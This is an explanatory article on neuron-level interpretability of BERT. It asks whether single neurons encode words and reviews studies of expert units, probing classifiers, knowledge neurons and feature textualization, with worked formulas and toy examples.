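# Do single neurons in BERT encode words?

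## BERT's neurons, and what it would mean for one to encode a word

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in October 2018. It takes in text and turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words on both sides of it. People usually add a small output layer and train the result for a task such as sorting reviews or finding the answer to a question in a passage. BERT is not built to chat or write. It is small by present standards and Google published its weights, so it became a standard model for research into what happens inside language models.

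BERT computes tens of thousands of intermediate numbers between its input and its output, and researchers call such a number a neuron. Whether a single neuron can encode, or stand for, a word such as "sofa" is hard to settle just by looking, because researchers use "neuron" for two different parts of the model and "encode" can mean at least four things.

### From a word to a vector

The most studied version of BERT, BERT-base uncased, ignores capital letters. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model accepts. Hugging Face, whose software most researchers use to run BERT, gives the default vocabulary as 30,522 tokens. "Sofa" is a single token, but rarer words are split into pieces. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings*, a blog post on the version that keeps capitals, shows "overbearing" split into "over" and "##bearing", where the hash marks indicate that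 the piece continues a word. Asking whether a neuron encodes a word therefore means asking about tokens, and a long, rare word may have no token of its own for a neuron to match. Some tokens are not words. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) tested directly on BERT the idea of a "sofa neuron", one that encodes the word "sofa", and its map of the vocabulary has about 7,000 entries that are non-English symbols or unused slots.

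The model receives "sofa" as a one-hot vector, a list of 30,522 numbers in which a single 1 marks the token and everything else is 0. One-hot vectors carry no meaning beyond identity: "sofa" is exactly as far from "couch" as it is from "tariff". BERT then multiplies the one-hot vector $x_w$ by a learned table $E$ with 30,522 rows and 768 columns. Because all but one of the entries are 0, the multiplication simply picks out the row for "sofa". To this row the model adds a vector $p$ for the token's position in the text and a vector $s$ for the segment it belongs to (BERT can take two passages at once), and it normalizes the sum:

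$$e = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x_w E + p + s)$$

LayerNorm shifts and scales the 768 numbers to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and offset to each. The result $e$ is the embedding of "sofa", which depends on the word's position and segment but not on the neighbouring words.

The twelve layers that follow add context to each token's vector. Each layer has two blocks. The self-attention block gives every position a weighted mixture of information from all positions, so that in "the cat slept on the sofa" the vector for "sofa" takes in information from "cat" and "slept". The feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. After each block, BERT adds the block's input to its output and normalizes the result. Each layer again outputs 768 numbers per token.

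From the first layer on, the numbers at the position of "sofa" depend on the rest of the sentence, so a neuron has no single activation for "sofa" until someone fixes a context. Baeumel and colleagues used the smallest context possible, the word alone between the markers that open and close every BERT input.

### What training asks for

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model mainly by hiding words. The procedure picks 15% of the token positions at random. For 80% of those it swaps the token for a special mask marker, for 10% it substitutes a random token, and for the remaining 10% it leaves the token alone. In their example, "my dog is hairy", the last word may give way to the marker, or turn into "apple", or stay. The model must predict the original token in every case. Since nothing tells it which of the visible words are genuine, training pushes it to keep a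 representation in context of every token, including the ones that nobody has hidden. (A second task, judging whether one passage really followed another in the source text, ran alongside.)

Neither training task specifies how BERT's neurons should represent words. The score for a hidden word depends only on the final vector at its position, from which an output layer computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. BERT would get the same score whether it encoded "sofa" in a dedicated neuron or across hundreds of neurons, as long as it predicted equally well. Finding out which it does therefore requires testing the trained model.

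### Two things called a neuron

Both kinds of neuron appear in the formula for the feed-forward block. Write $x$ for the 768 numbers that enter it at one position:

$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(xW_1 + b_1), \qquad y = hW_2 + b_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} h_i\, v_i + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072. GELU is a nonlinear function that acts on each of these separately. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged, maps large negative ones to almost 0, and never goes below about −0.17. The matrix $W_2$ brings the list back to 768 numbers, and $v_i$ is its $i$-th row.

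A hidden unit is one of the 3,072 numbers $h_i$ in a layer, and an output coordinate is one of the 768 numbers the layer passes on. The twelve layers together have 36,864 hidden units and 9,216 output coordinates at each position in the text.

The sum on the right, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also uses, shows how the two relate. Each hidden unit has an input pattern, which is its column of $W_1$, and a fixed vector $v_i$ that it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the pattern a key and the vector a value, and treat the block as a memory that matches keys and returns values. They studied a 16-layer model that predicts the next word, not BERT, but the same algebra applies. Each output coordinate is a total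 to which every hidden unit in the block can contribute, so it has no key of its own. In their model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 hidden units in a layer.

Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "neuron". Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call any single dimension of any component's output a neuron, and give the 768 outputs of a BERT-base layer as their example. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the term only for hidden units and say that a neuron has fired when its value is positive. Baeumel and colleagues studied output coordinates, which they read just before the normalization at the end of the layer. The choice can change the answer, since the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately but not on individual output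 coordinates.

### Activation and cosine similarity

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings had three numbers instead of 768, with "sofa" at (2, 1, 0) and "tariff" at (0, 1, 2). Suppose also that they went directly into a hidden unit with input weights (1, 0.5, −1) and bias −0.5. For "sofa" the unit computes 2 + 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 2, which GELU turns into 1.95, so the unit is on. For "tariff" it computes 0 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −2, which GELU turns into −0.05, so the unit is practically off.

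Cosine similarity compares two vectors with each other and involves no neuron. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite vectors through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for vectors that point the same way. Each toy embedding has length √5 and their dot product is 1, so the similarity of "sofa" and "tariff" is 1/5, or 0.2. Doubling the vector for "sofa" to (4, 2, 0) doesn't change its direction, so its similarity to the original is exactly 1, but the hidden unit's activation rises from 1.95 to 4.50. Length affects activation but not similarity, which matters when comparing a real token with an artificial input whose length can grow.

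In BERT's embedding space, Baeumel and colleagues report a similarity of 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch", 0.33 between "sofa" and "pillows", and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Only about 100 tokens have a similarity above 0.3 to "sofa", while roughly half of the vocabulary falls between 0.1 and 0.2. A similarity of 0.15 is therefore what we would expect between "sofa" and a word picked more or less at random.

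### Four things "encode" can mean

When someone claims that neuron $n$ encodes the word $w$, the claim may be any of these:

- *Top token*: $w$ excites $n$ more than any other token does.
- *Selectivity*: $n$ responds to $w$ and to little else.
- *Readout*: from the activation of $n$ one can tell whether the input was $w$.
- *Effect*: changing $n$ changes what the model does with $w$.

Being the top token is the easiest of these to establish and proves the least. If we feed BERT every vocabulary item in turn and record the activation of $n$ each time, one item will come out highest, as it would in a network with random weights. With one top token each, the 9,216 output coordinates can cover at most 9,216 of the 30,522 tokens, so at least 21,306 tokens are top for none of them. The hidden units outnumber the vocabulary, so counting alone doesn't rule out every token being top for at least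 one of them.

Testing selectivity requires the whole list of activations, not only its first entry, and a decision about how much response to other tokens is tolerable. To test readout, researchers typically train a simple classifier on activations and measure how well it recovers the property. Sajjad and colleagues warn that such a classifier may learn the task on its own instead of revealing what information the neurons carry. To test effect, researchers intervene on the neuron, commonly by ablation, in which they hold it at 0 or some other fixed value, run the model again and see what changes. Feldhus and Kopf make much the same distinction in their catalogue of ways to check a neuron's description, with measures such as specificity and purity on the input side and interventions on the output side.

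An invented hidden unit shows how far these can come apart. Say that vocabulary feeding gives the following activations:

| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| sofa | 3.1 |
| tariff | 3.0 |
| tuesday | 2.9 |
| couch | 0.2 |
| every other token | between −0.1 and 0.2 |

"Sofa" is the top token, so a researcher who looks only at the top token will label this a sofa neuron. But the neuron is not selective for "sofa", since two unrelated words activate it almost as much and the nearest synonym doesn't activate it at all. Readout partly works, because an activation around 3 narrows 30,522 candidates to three. In a real sentence, though, the surrounding words could easily shift the activation by 0.1 and change the order of those three. The table doesn't show the neuron's effect, which depends on the vector $v_i$ that it adds to the output. If $v_i$ is close to zero, BERT will handle "sofa" the same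 way with the neuron deleted.

In theory, a neuron can also identify a word by its lowest activation. Suppose an output coordinate is 1.0 for every token except "sofa", for which it is −6.0. "Sofa" ranks last, but a single threshold identifies it without error. (A hidden unit could not do quite this, because GELU keeps its output from falling far below zero.) Searching only for the input that activates a neuron most would miss this case.

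A study can therefore refute one of the four claims without refuting the others. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single neurons do not encode words after measuring how strongly inputs excite neurons and how closely artificial inputs resemble words. They did not ablate anything, so their conclusion does not cover the claim about effect.

### The precedent in image models

People expected single neurons to have readable meanings largely because many neurons in image classifiers seemed to. Researchers studied those neurons with activation maximization. They start from random noise, freeze the network, and repeatedly alter the image by gradient ascent to raise the chosen neuron's activation. The resulting picture should show what the neuron detects. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), applied this method to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and obtained pictures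 that people can often name at a glance. Google Research's short post announcing the work, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

Even so, labelling the neurons took some care. One neuron's picture looked like the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several different pictures for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with about the right colour and texture. Another neuron responded to various kinds of balls. But the researchers also found one that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, and they took such cases to suggest that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

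The method is harder to apply to BERT than to image models because text is discrete. Any grid of pixel values is an image a person can look at, even if it shows only noise, but a point halfway between the one-hot vectors for "sofa" and "couch" is not a readable word. Researchers can require the learned input to be a real token, which keeps it readable but restricts the search, or they can follow the gradient without that restriction and then check which words, if any, are near the result.

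## The view that some neurons answer to one word or one nameable concept

Research on image models gave people a reason to expect that some neurons in text models would respond to one thing, such as sofas or capital cities, and to little else. The view requires only some of BERT's neurons to respond to a single word, or to a single concept that a person can name.

Researchers have looked for neurons that respond to one word or concept by checking which neurons become active when a concept is present, training classifiers on neuron activations, and changing neurons to see how BERT's predictions change. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2024. They have found many neurons that track something nameable, but the better results are for topics and grammatical categories more than words, and usually for groups of neurons rather than single ones.

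### Neurons that pick out a word sense

If a neuron responds to sofas, ranking sentences from highest to lowest activation should put the ones about sofas first. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, ran this test on ten language models with 1,641 concepts. For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that do not. Because a neuron has a separate activation at every token, they scored each sentence by the neuron's highest activation on any token. They used this score directly to classify the sentences, without training a separate classifier.

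They measured the quality of the sorting by average precision. Go down the sorted list and stop at each sentence that contains the concept. At every stop, work out what share of the sentences so far contain it, and average these shares over all the stops:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{j=1}^{N_+}\frac{j}{r_j}$$

Here $N_+$ is the number of sentences that contain the concept and $r_j$ is the position in the list of the $j$-th of them. Take six sentences, three with "sofa", and an invented neuron that sorts them like this:

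| Position | Contains "sofa" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 4.1 |
| 2 | yes | 3.6 |
| 3 | no | 3.3 |
| 4 | yes | 2.9 |
| 5 | no | 1.0 |
| 6 | no | 0.4 |

The stops come at positions 1, 2 and 4, where the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, for an average of 0.92. Perfect sorting gives 1, and random activations give about 0.5 on a large set with equal numbers of both kinds.

Suau and colleagues call a neuron an expert unit for a concept when its average precision passes a threshold. They chose the threshold at which the number of concepts with an expert unit best tracked the models' performance on standard language tasks. The resulting thresholds, 0.997 for word senses and 0.985 for homographs, are very strict. With 500 sentences that express the concept and 500 that don't, a single wrong sentence at the top of an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the average precision to 0.988, which is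 below the word-sense threshold.

The 1,344 word senses come from WordNet, a database that lists the meanings of English words separately. For these, the sentences without the concept do not contain the word at all. For the 297 homographs, both piles contain the same word with different meanings, such as "chair" for a seat and "chair" for a professor's post. These are some of the counts:

| Model | Word senses with an expert (of 1,344) | Homographs with an expert (of 297) |
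|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 14 | 17 |
| BERT-large | 101 | 17 |
| DistilBERT | 49 | 17 |
| RoBERTa-large | 197 | 15 |
| GPT-2 large | 202 | 10 |

DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, RoBERTa has BERT's design but a different training procedure and data, and GPT-2 predicts the next word. The two BERT models here are the versions that distinguish capital from lowercase letters.

BERT-base had experts for only 31 of 1,641 concepts, or 1.9%, even though the search covered 82,944 candidates. These were the outputs of every linear map in each layer, including numbers inside the self-attention block that are neither hidden units nor output coordinates. But the count depends heavily on the threshold. In RoBERTa-large, almost every word sense had a unit with an average precision above 0.90, and at a threshold of 0.95 the median sense had seven such units. Oddly, DistilBERT had experts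 for more than three times as many senses as BERT-base, the model it imitates. The DistilBERT tested was the version without capitals, which may explain part of the difference, but the exact figure of 14 deserves little weight either way.

A bigger problem for the view is that a neuron can get a near-perfect score without responding specifically to the word. Few of the sentences without "sofa" will mention furniture, so the activation of a neuron that responds to furniture in general will rank the sentences with "sofa" above the rest almost as well as that of a neuron that responds only to "sofa". Using the highest activation in each sentence adds to the ambiguity, because the peak may fall on "cushion" rather than "sofa".

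Suau and colleagues found signs of just this when they compared the units that scored best for different concepts. They took the top 1% of units in RoBERTa-large for each concept and divided the number that two concepts share by the number that appear in either list. "Chair" in the sense of a seat had an overlap of 0.46 with "table" and 0.36 with "bed". An overlap of 0.46 means that about 63% of the top units for "chair" were also top units for "table". "Chair" in the sense of a professor's post overlapped instead with "fellow" and "director". These units respond to meaning, which is good evidence for nameable concepts, but many of them plainly do not belong to one word. (The comparison covers more than 2,000 units per concept, so the single best unit for "chair" could still be more exclusive than the rest.)

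The homograph test removes part of the ambiguity, because a neuron that merely detects the word "chair" can't separate two sets of sentences that both contain it. BERT-base has experts for 17 of the 297 homographs, which suggests that a few of its neurons do distinguish meanings. The lack of experts for the other 280 isn't evidence against neurons for the words themselves, since a neuron that responded to "chair" in every sense would fail this test by design.

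Because most words are rare, a test with equal numbers of sentences with and without a word can also make a neuron look much more selective than it is on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron's activation passes some cutoff for every sentence containing "sofa" and for 1% of other sentences. In a test set with 500 of each, 505 sentences pass, and 99% of them contain "sofa". In a million sentences of ordinary text, perhaps 100 contain "sofa", but about 10,000 others also pass, so only about 1% of the sentences that pass contain the word.

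The study also tested ten trained models but no untrained network, so its counts don't show how many of BERT's experts result from training. Even with random weights, every neuron has some token that activates it most. If that token is "sofa" and it still ranks first once context is taken into account, the neuron will perfectly separate sentences with "sofa" from those without it. A search through tens of thousands of random neurons might find some experts too.

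Suau and colleagues list errors in their sentence labels as a limitation, and suggest that homographs may need a set of units. Sajjad and colleagues object that all methods of this type score each neuron alone, so they miss neurons that represent a concept only in combination.

There is some evidence that expert units affect what a model does, but it comes from GPT-2 large rather than BERT. Suau and colleagues gave the model the opening "Once upon a time" and fixed the top expert units for "bird" at their typical values for text about birds. With 40 units fixed, the continuation was about treasures and a horse. With 60 it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200 it broke down into repetitions of "bird". Two hundred units are 0.048% of the 414,720 they analyzed, so the result supports the idea that a small part of the network handles birds, but not that a single neuron does, since fixing the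 top 40 produced no birds in this example.

### Small groups of neurons that predict grammar

A trained classifier can combine neurons, which a search that scores them one by one cannot. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained classifiers to read grammatical and semantic labels off BERT and three other models. For BERT they joined the outputs of all twelve layers and the embedding, 13 × 768 = 9,984 numbers for each word. These are output coordinates, apart from the 768 that belong to the embedding. The classifier gives each neuron a weight for each label, and training minimizes

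$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid w_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $t_i$ is the correct label of word $w_i$ and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The sum over words rewards correct labels. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes the absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them towards zero, which favours a few specialized neurons. The $\lambda_2$ term penalizes squared weights, which lets neurons that carry the same information share the load. After training, the researchers ranked the neurons by the size of their weights, kept the top of the list, trained a new classifier on those alone, and added neurons until the accuracy came close to that of the full set.

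| Task on BERT | Accuracy with all 9,984 | Neurons kept | Accuracy with those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0% | 400 | 95.9% |
| Semantic category (location, event and so on) | 92.1% | 400 | 92.1% |
| Phrase boundaries | 95.0% | 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Detailed syntactic role | 92.2% | 1,500 | 92.4% |

Four percent of the neurons are enough to tell nouns, verbs and adverbs apart, and 250 neurons still reach 93.7% accuracy. Syntax requires more neurons, but which ones are kept matters much less than it does for parts of speech. When the researchers kept 20% of the neurons in the trained classifier and set the others to zero, the best 20% gave 75% accuracy on syntactic roles and a random 20% gave 71%. For parts of speech, the best 20% gave 90% and a random 20% gave 28%.

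The researchers also checked that the classifier was not just memorizing each word's label. They gave each word an arbitrary label, trained the classifier on those labels too, and subtracted that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. For parts of speech, the difference rose from 14 points with all neurons to 32 points with the best 400. A smaller set leaves the classifier less room to memorize, so the larger difference is fairly good evidence that the 400 neurons carry grammatical information.

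The labels for interjections and for words that mark equality, as in "as tall as you", needed few neurons, while those for plural proper nouns and the beginnings of verb phrases needed many. The label for "to" is the study's closest test of a single word, because in the tag set used it covers only that word. It was among the labels that needed few neurons across the models. But "to" is one of the most common words in English and has little meaning of its own, so it's a poor guide to how BERT encodes a word like "sofa". Durrani and colleagues also found BERT to be the most distributed of the four models. Its important neurons were spread across every layer, and many of them were important for several labels. XLNet, a model of the same size with a different training task, had neurons that were more exclusive to one label.

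Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected to how such studies evaluate their neuron rankings. The studies use a classifier to rank the neurons, then test the ranking with a classifier of the same kind. High accuracy may mean that the ranking found the right neurons, or just that the classifier can perform well even with mediocre ones.

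To separate these, they paired two classifiers with rankings from different methods. One was a linear classifier like Durrani and colleagues'. The other, which they call Gaussian, assumes that each neuron's activations follow a bell curve. They also introduced a ranking that needs no classifier. For tense, for example, it averages each neuron's activations over all past-tense words and over all present-tense words, then puts the neurons with the largest difference between the two averages first. For comparison, they tried a random ranking and each ranking in reverse. They mainly tested multilingual BERT, in 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

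In slightly under half of these cases, good rankings always beat random ones and random ones always beat reversed ones, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons, apparently because the Gaussian classifier had memorized words. Sometimes the reverse happened, because the activations did not follow a bell curve. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a study has found the right neurons.

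The objection is less serious for the rankings themselves. With a single classifier, top-ranked neurons generally did better than random neurons, and random neurons did better than bottom-ranked ones. The three rankings also always had more neurons in common than the roughly 1.7 expected by chance from three random sets of 100 out of 768. For small sets, the linear classifier did better with neurons from the Gaussian ranking than with its own, so the linear method seems to miss some good neurons. If that carries over to the earlier study, fewer than 400 neurons from a better ranking would be enough for parts of speech.

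Sajjad and colleagues point out a more technical weakness. The spread of activations differs strikingly between layers, and a neuron whose activations are ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution, so ranking by weight places it too low. Rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training reduces the problem. They also note that classifiers can only find what someone has labelled in advance. The method would miss a BERT neuron for a concept that no linguist has a tag for.

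### Information that BERT carries but does not use

A classifier may detect tense from a neuron that BERT does not use. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also changed the neurons' values and looked at what the model predicted. They did not mask any words, so the unmodified model should return each original word.

Setting neurons to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 output coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, caused no additional errors in the output. With 600 to 700 zeroed, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Zeroing rarely turned one form of a word into another.

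It worked much better to push neurons towards the values they would have for a different form of the word. For a change from present to past, the new activation of neuron $i$ is

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q_i^{\text{past}} - q_i^{\text{present}}\bigr)$$

where $q_i^{\text{past}}$ and $q_i^{\text{present}}$ are the neuron's average activations for past-tense and present-tense words. The factor $\alpha_i$ is largest for the neurons at the top of the ranking. A change counts as successful if the model now predicts the same word in another form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". In layer 2 of multilingual BERT, pushing 50 neurons for Spanish gender succeeded in 37% of cases. Zeroing the same 50 neurons succeeded in none.

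The researchers ran the same test on the cased version of English BERT-base. Pushing 20 to 30 neurons in one layer, chosen by the difference in averages, changed the tense of 47% to 55% of the words, depending on the layer. Pushing 40 to 90 neurons changed grammatical number in only 9% to 22% of cases.

The Gaussian ranking had given the best classifier results for small sets of neurons, but it was usually the worst at finding neurons that had the intended effect when changed. The simple difference in averages was usually the best at this, although it had done less well with classifiers. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information in a neuron and the information the model uses overlap but aren't the same.

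The difference between a neuron that responds to a word and one that BERT uses is probably the most important distinction for anyone who wants to call something a sofa neuron. A neuron may respond to "sofa" every time because a neuron in an earlier layer does, even though nothing later in the network depends on it. BERT may also use a neuron but be unaffected when it is zeroed, because other neurons carry the same information, so the lack of an effect doesn't show that the neuron is unused.

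The successful changes may reveal little about how BERT processes ordinary sentences. The factor $\alpha_i$ goes up to 8, so the most important neurons move by up to eight times the usual difference between past and present, and BERT may never produce such vectors by itself. The effective groups in English also had 20 neurons or more and controlled tense or number across many words, so they don't show that a single neuron encodes a word.

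### Knowledge neurons

The boldest claim about small numbers of neurons in BERT concerns facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons BERT uses to fill in a blank such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They studied the hidden units of the cased version of BERT-base at the position of the blank, where a mask marker replaces the answer. A unit that helps with this task therefore cannot be responding to the word "Dublin" in the input, and could encode the word only by helping BERT produce it.

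To measure a unit's contribution, they change its activation $w_i$ gradually from 0 to the value $\bar w_i$ that it normally has for the prompt, and add up the effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\,\bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice they approximate the integral with 20 steps. Only one unit moves in this formula, so the integral has a simple value:

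$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$$

If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the unit at zero, the unit's score is 0.15. As the formula stands, a high score means that setting this one unit to zero would greatly lower the probability of the correct answer.

For each prompt, the method keeps the units that score more than a fifth of the highest score. Some of these units could respond to the prompt's wording rather than the fact, so the method uses several prompts for each fact and keeps only the units selected for most of them. The test covered 27,738 facts of 34 types, with over 250,000 prompts.

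"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 units per fact, but the procedure largely fixes this number in advance, so it is weak evidence that BERT's knowledge is concentrated. The researchers first required a unit to appear in 70% of the prompts, then raised or lowered this threshold for each type of fact until the average number of units was between 2 and 5. The size of the effect from changing so few units can count as a finding. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

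This result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula selects units by how much the answer depends on them. The comparison with units chosen for high activation is more informative. Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure with activation as the score, which gave 3.96 units per fact. Zeroing these units lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.5%, and doubling them also lowered it slightly. Even two facts of different types shared about half of these units. The most active units in BERT are therefore mostly not the ones the answer depends on, and a search based only on activation can easily pick units that are active on almost any text.

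The knowledge neurons were more specific. Two facts of different types shared an average of 0.09 knowledge neurons. The researchers also tested the neurons on new text from the web, which provides independent evidence because the search for the neurons had not used it. The neurons' average activation was 0.49 on texts that contained both names in a fact, with the answer hidden, compared with 0.02 on texts chosen only for containing the first name and about zero on random text.

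Still, it would be wrong to call any of these a Dublin neuron, because they seem to respond to talk of a capital, where "Dublin" is the word that fits. The units for this fact had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that calls Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and −0.30 on one about enjoying Dublin that doesn't mention capitals. Facts of the same type also shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four units, so some units probably respond to a whole type of fact.

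In a further experiment, the researchers tried to replace facts. Each hidden unit adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, and from this vector they subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34% of cases, and never when they changed random units instead. This shows that changing these units can steer BERT's answers. It is weaker evidence that the units held the original fact, because anything added to the vector of a unit that is active on the prompt will reach the output, and a random unit is likely to be inactive.

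Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to a rule of grammar, which few people would call a fact. The rule is that "those" goes with "horses" and "that" with "horse". They used 1,000 pairs of sentences, with one correct and one incorrect sentence in each, to look for the hidden units on which BERT's choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those" depends. Two units stood out. Unit 1094 in the tenth layer (the paper once prints 1004) turned up for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and unit 2096 in the eleventh layer for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Neither unit turned up for words of the opposite grammatical number.

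Setting the plural unit to zero made BERT less likely to predict plural words in general, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used to find the unit. Most singular words became more likely. But "scattered" also became less likely, although it tends to occur with plural nouns without being plural itself, and can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the unit reflects which words often appear together more than it reflects a rule of grammar.

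Niu and colleagues also found that zeroing the units they had located seldom changed which word BERT preferred. BERT picked the correct word in all of the test sentences before the change and in 94.8% afterwards. In three similar sets, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. This is compatible with the large effects that Dai and colleagues reported, because those were relative changes in probability. If the probability of "Dublin" falls by 29%, from 0.60 to 0.43, BERT still answers "Dublin" unless another word has a probability above 0.43. Because so few answers changed, Niu and colleagues argue that the units concentrate information but the rest of the model determines the answer, and that "knowledge" is the wrong word for what the units hold.

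The low rate could also come from redundancy. If other units also encode plural number, zeroing one will seldom be enough, just as multilingual BERT could lose hundreds of output coordinates without making more errors. The claim that this unit encodes plural number could then still be true, but it would be one of several units that do.

The plural unit is the best single candidate in this literature for a neuron that encodes a word. It has a plain label that nearly fits, and changing it has a measurable effect in the expected direction. But the label names a grammatical category that covers thousands of words, and the search chose the neuron for its effect on four of them. The search did not measure what else activates it in ordinary text.

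Later work has applied these methods to other models and tasks. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text, and stresses the need to consider differences in activation when choosing neurons. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) used a similar gradient method on BERT-based models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They found that a few feed-forward neurons and attention heads are key to this judgement. They warn that the method measures how much a neuron matters, not what it does, so it cannot by itself identify the word or concept a neuron might encode.

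## The view that no single neuron stands for a word

Searches for expert units and knowledge neurons start from a concept or a fact and look for neurons that match it, whereas Baeumel and colleagues started from the neuron. For each of 924 output coordinates in BERT, they found the token that activates it most. They also used gradient ascent to learn the input that does so when the input need not be a token. The learned inputs activated the neurons about 33 times as strongly as the best tokens did, and did not resemble any word. The researchers concluded that single neurons in BERT do not encode words.

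They presented the work in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models. They call the method feature textualization, after feature visualization, which researchers use on image models. All the experiments use Google's pretrained BERT-base uncased, with no further training for a task.

### Feeding BERT every token

Vocabulary feeding is simple to repeat. The experimenter places a single token, such as "sofa", between the start and end markers, runs BERT on this three-position input, and records the activations at the middle position. After doing this for all 30,522 tokens, the experimenter looks up each neuron's top token, the one that gave it its highest activation. Each run gives the activations of all 9,216 output coordinates, so studying more neurons takes no more runs.

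Baeumel and colleagues read the activations at the output of the last dense layer in each of BERT's twelve layers, before the final normalization. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, this dense layer is the multiplication by $W_2$. The software adds the block's input back in and normalizes before it returns a layer's outputs, so anyone repeating the test needs to read the activations directly from the dense layer instead.

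Because of this choice, the recorded numbers include only what the feed-forward block contributes at that layer. They leave out any information about "sofa" that reaches the next layer only because BERT adds the block's input back to its output.

The code also contains dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. Dropout has to be off during the test, or the same token will give a different activation every time.

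### Learning an input that need not be a word

For the learned input, a free vector $x$ of 30,522 numbers takes the place of the token's one-hot vector. Its entries can take any value, including fractions and negative numbers. BERT turns it into an embedding exactly as it would a one-hot vector, and passes the result through the layers. If $a_i(x)$ is the resulting activation of neuron $i$, each update changes the free vector by

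$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a_i(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x a_i(x)$ lists how much the activation would rise for a small increase in each of the 30,522 entries. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far to move. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a neuron.
2. Choose how many positions to learn. Baeumel and colleagues learned one, to keep things simple.
3. Build the starting input from the one-hot vector of the start marker, a random vector of 30,522 numbers, and the one-hot vector of the end marker.
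4. Run BERT on this input, with its weights and the two markers frozen.
5. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation and update the free vector.

They repeated steps 4 and 5 for 5,000 updates per neuron, with a learning rate of 100, and found that the activation reliably levelled off by then.

A toy example shows how a free vector can beat every token. Suppose the vocabulary has only "sofa", with embedding (2, 1, 0), and "tariff", with embedding (0, 1, 2). Take a neuron with input weights (1, 0.5, −1) and bias −0.5, and leave out the normalization and the nonlinear function. The neuron's activation for a free vector $(x_1, x_2)$ is then

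$$a = 2.5\,x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 - 0.5$$

"Sofa" is the vector (1, 0) and gives an activation of 2.0. "Tariff" is (0, 1) and gives −2.0. The gradient is always (2.5, −1.5), so each update adds some of the "sofa" vector and subtracts some of the "tariff" vector. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates lead to (3, −1), which is three times "sofa" minus "tariff". Its activation is 8.5, more than four times that of "sofa".

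In the toy example, the activation would keep growing forever, but LayerNorm prevents this in BERT. However large the entries of $x$ become, LayerNorm brings the 768 numbers back to a length of √768, or about 27.7, before applying its learned scale and offset. This limits the size of the embedding, and therefore the activation.

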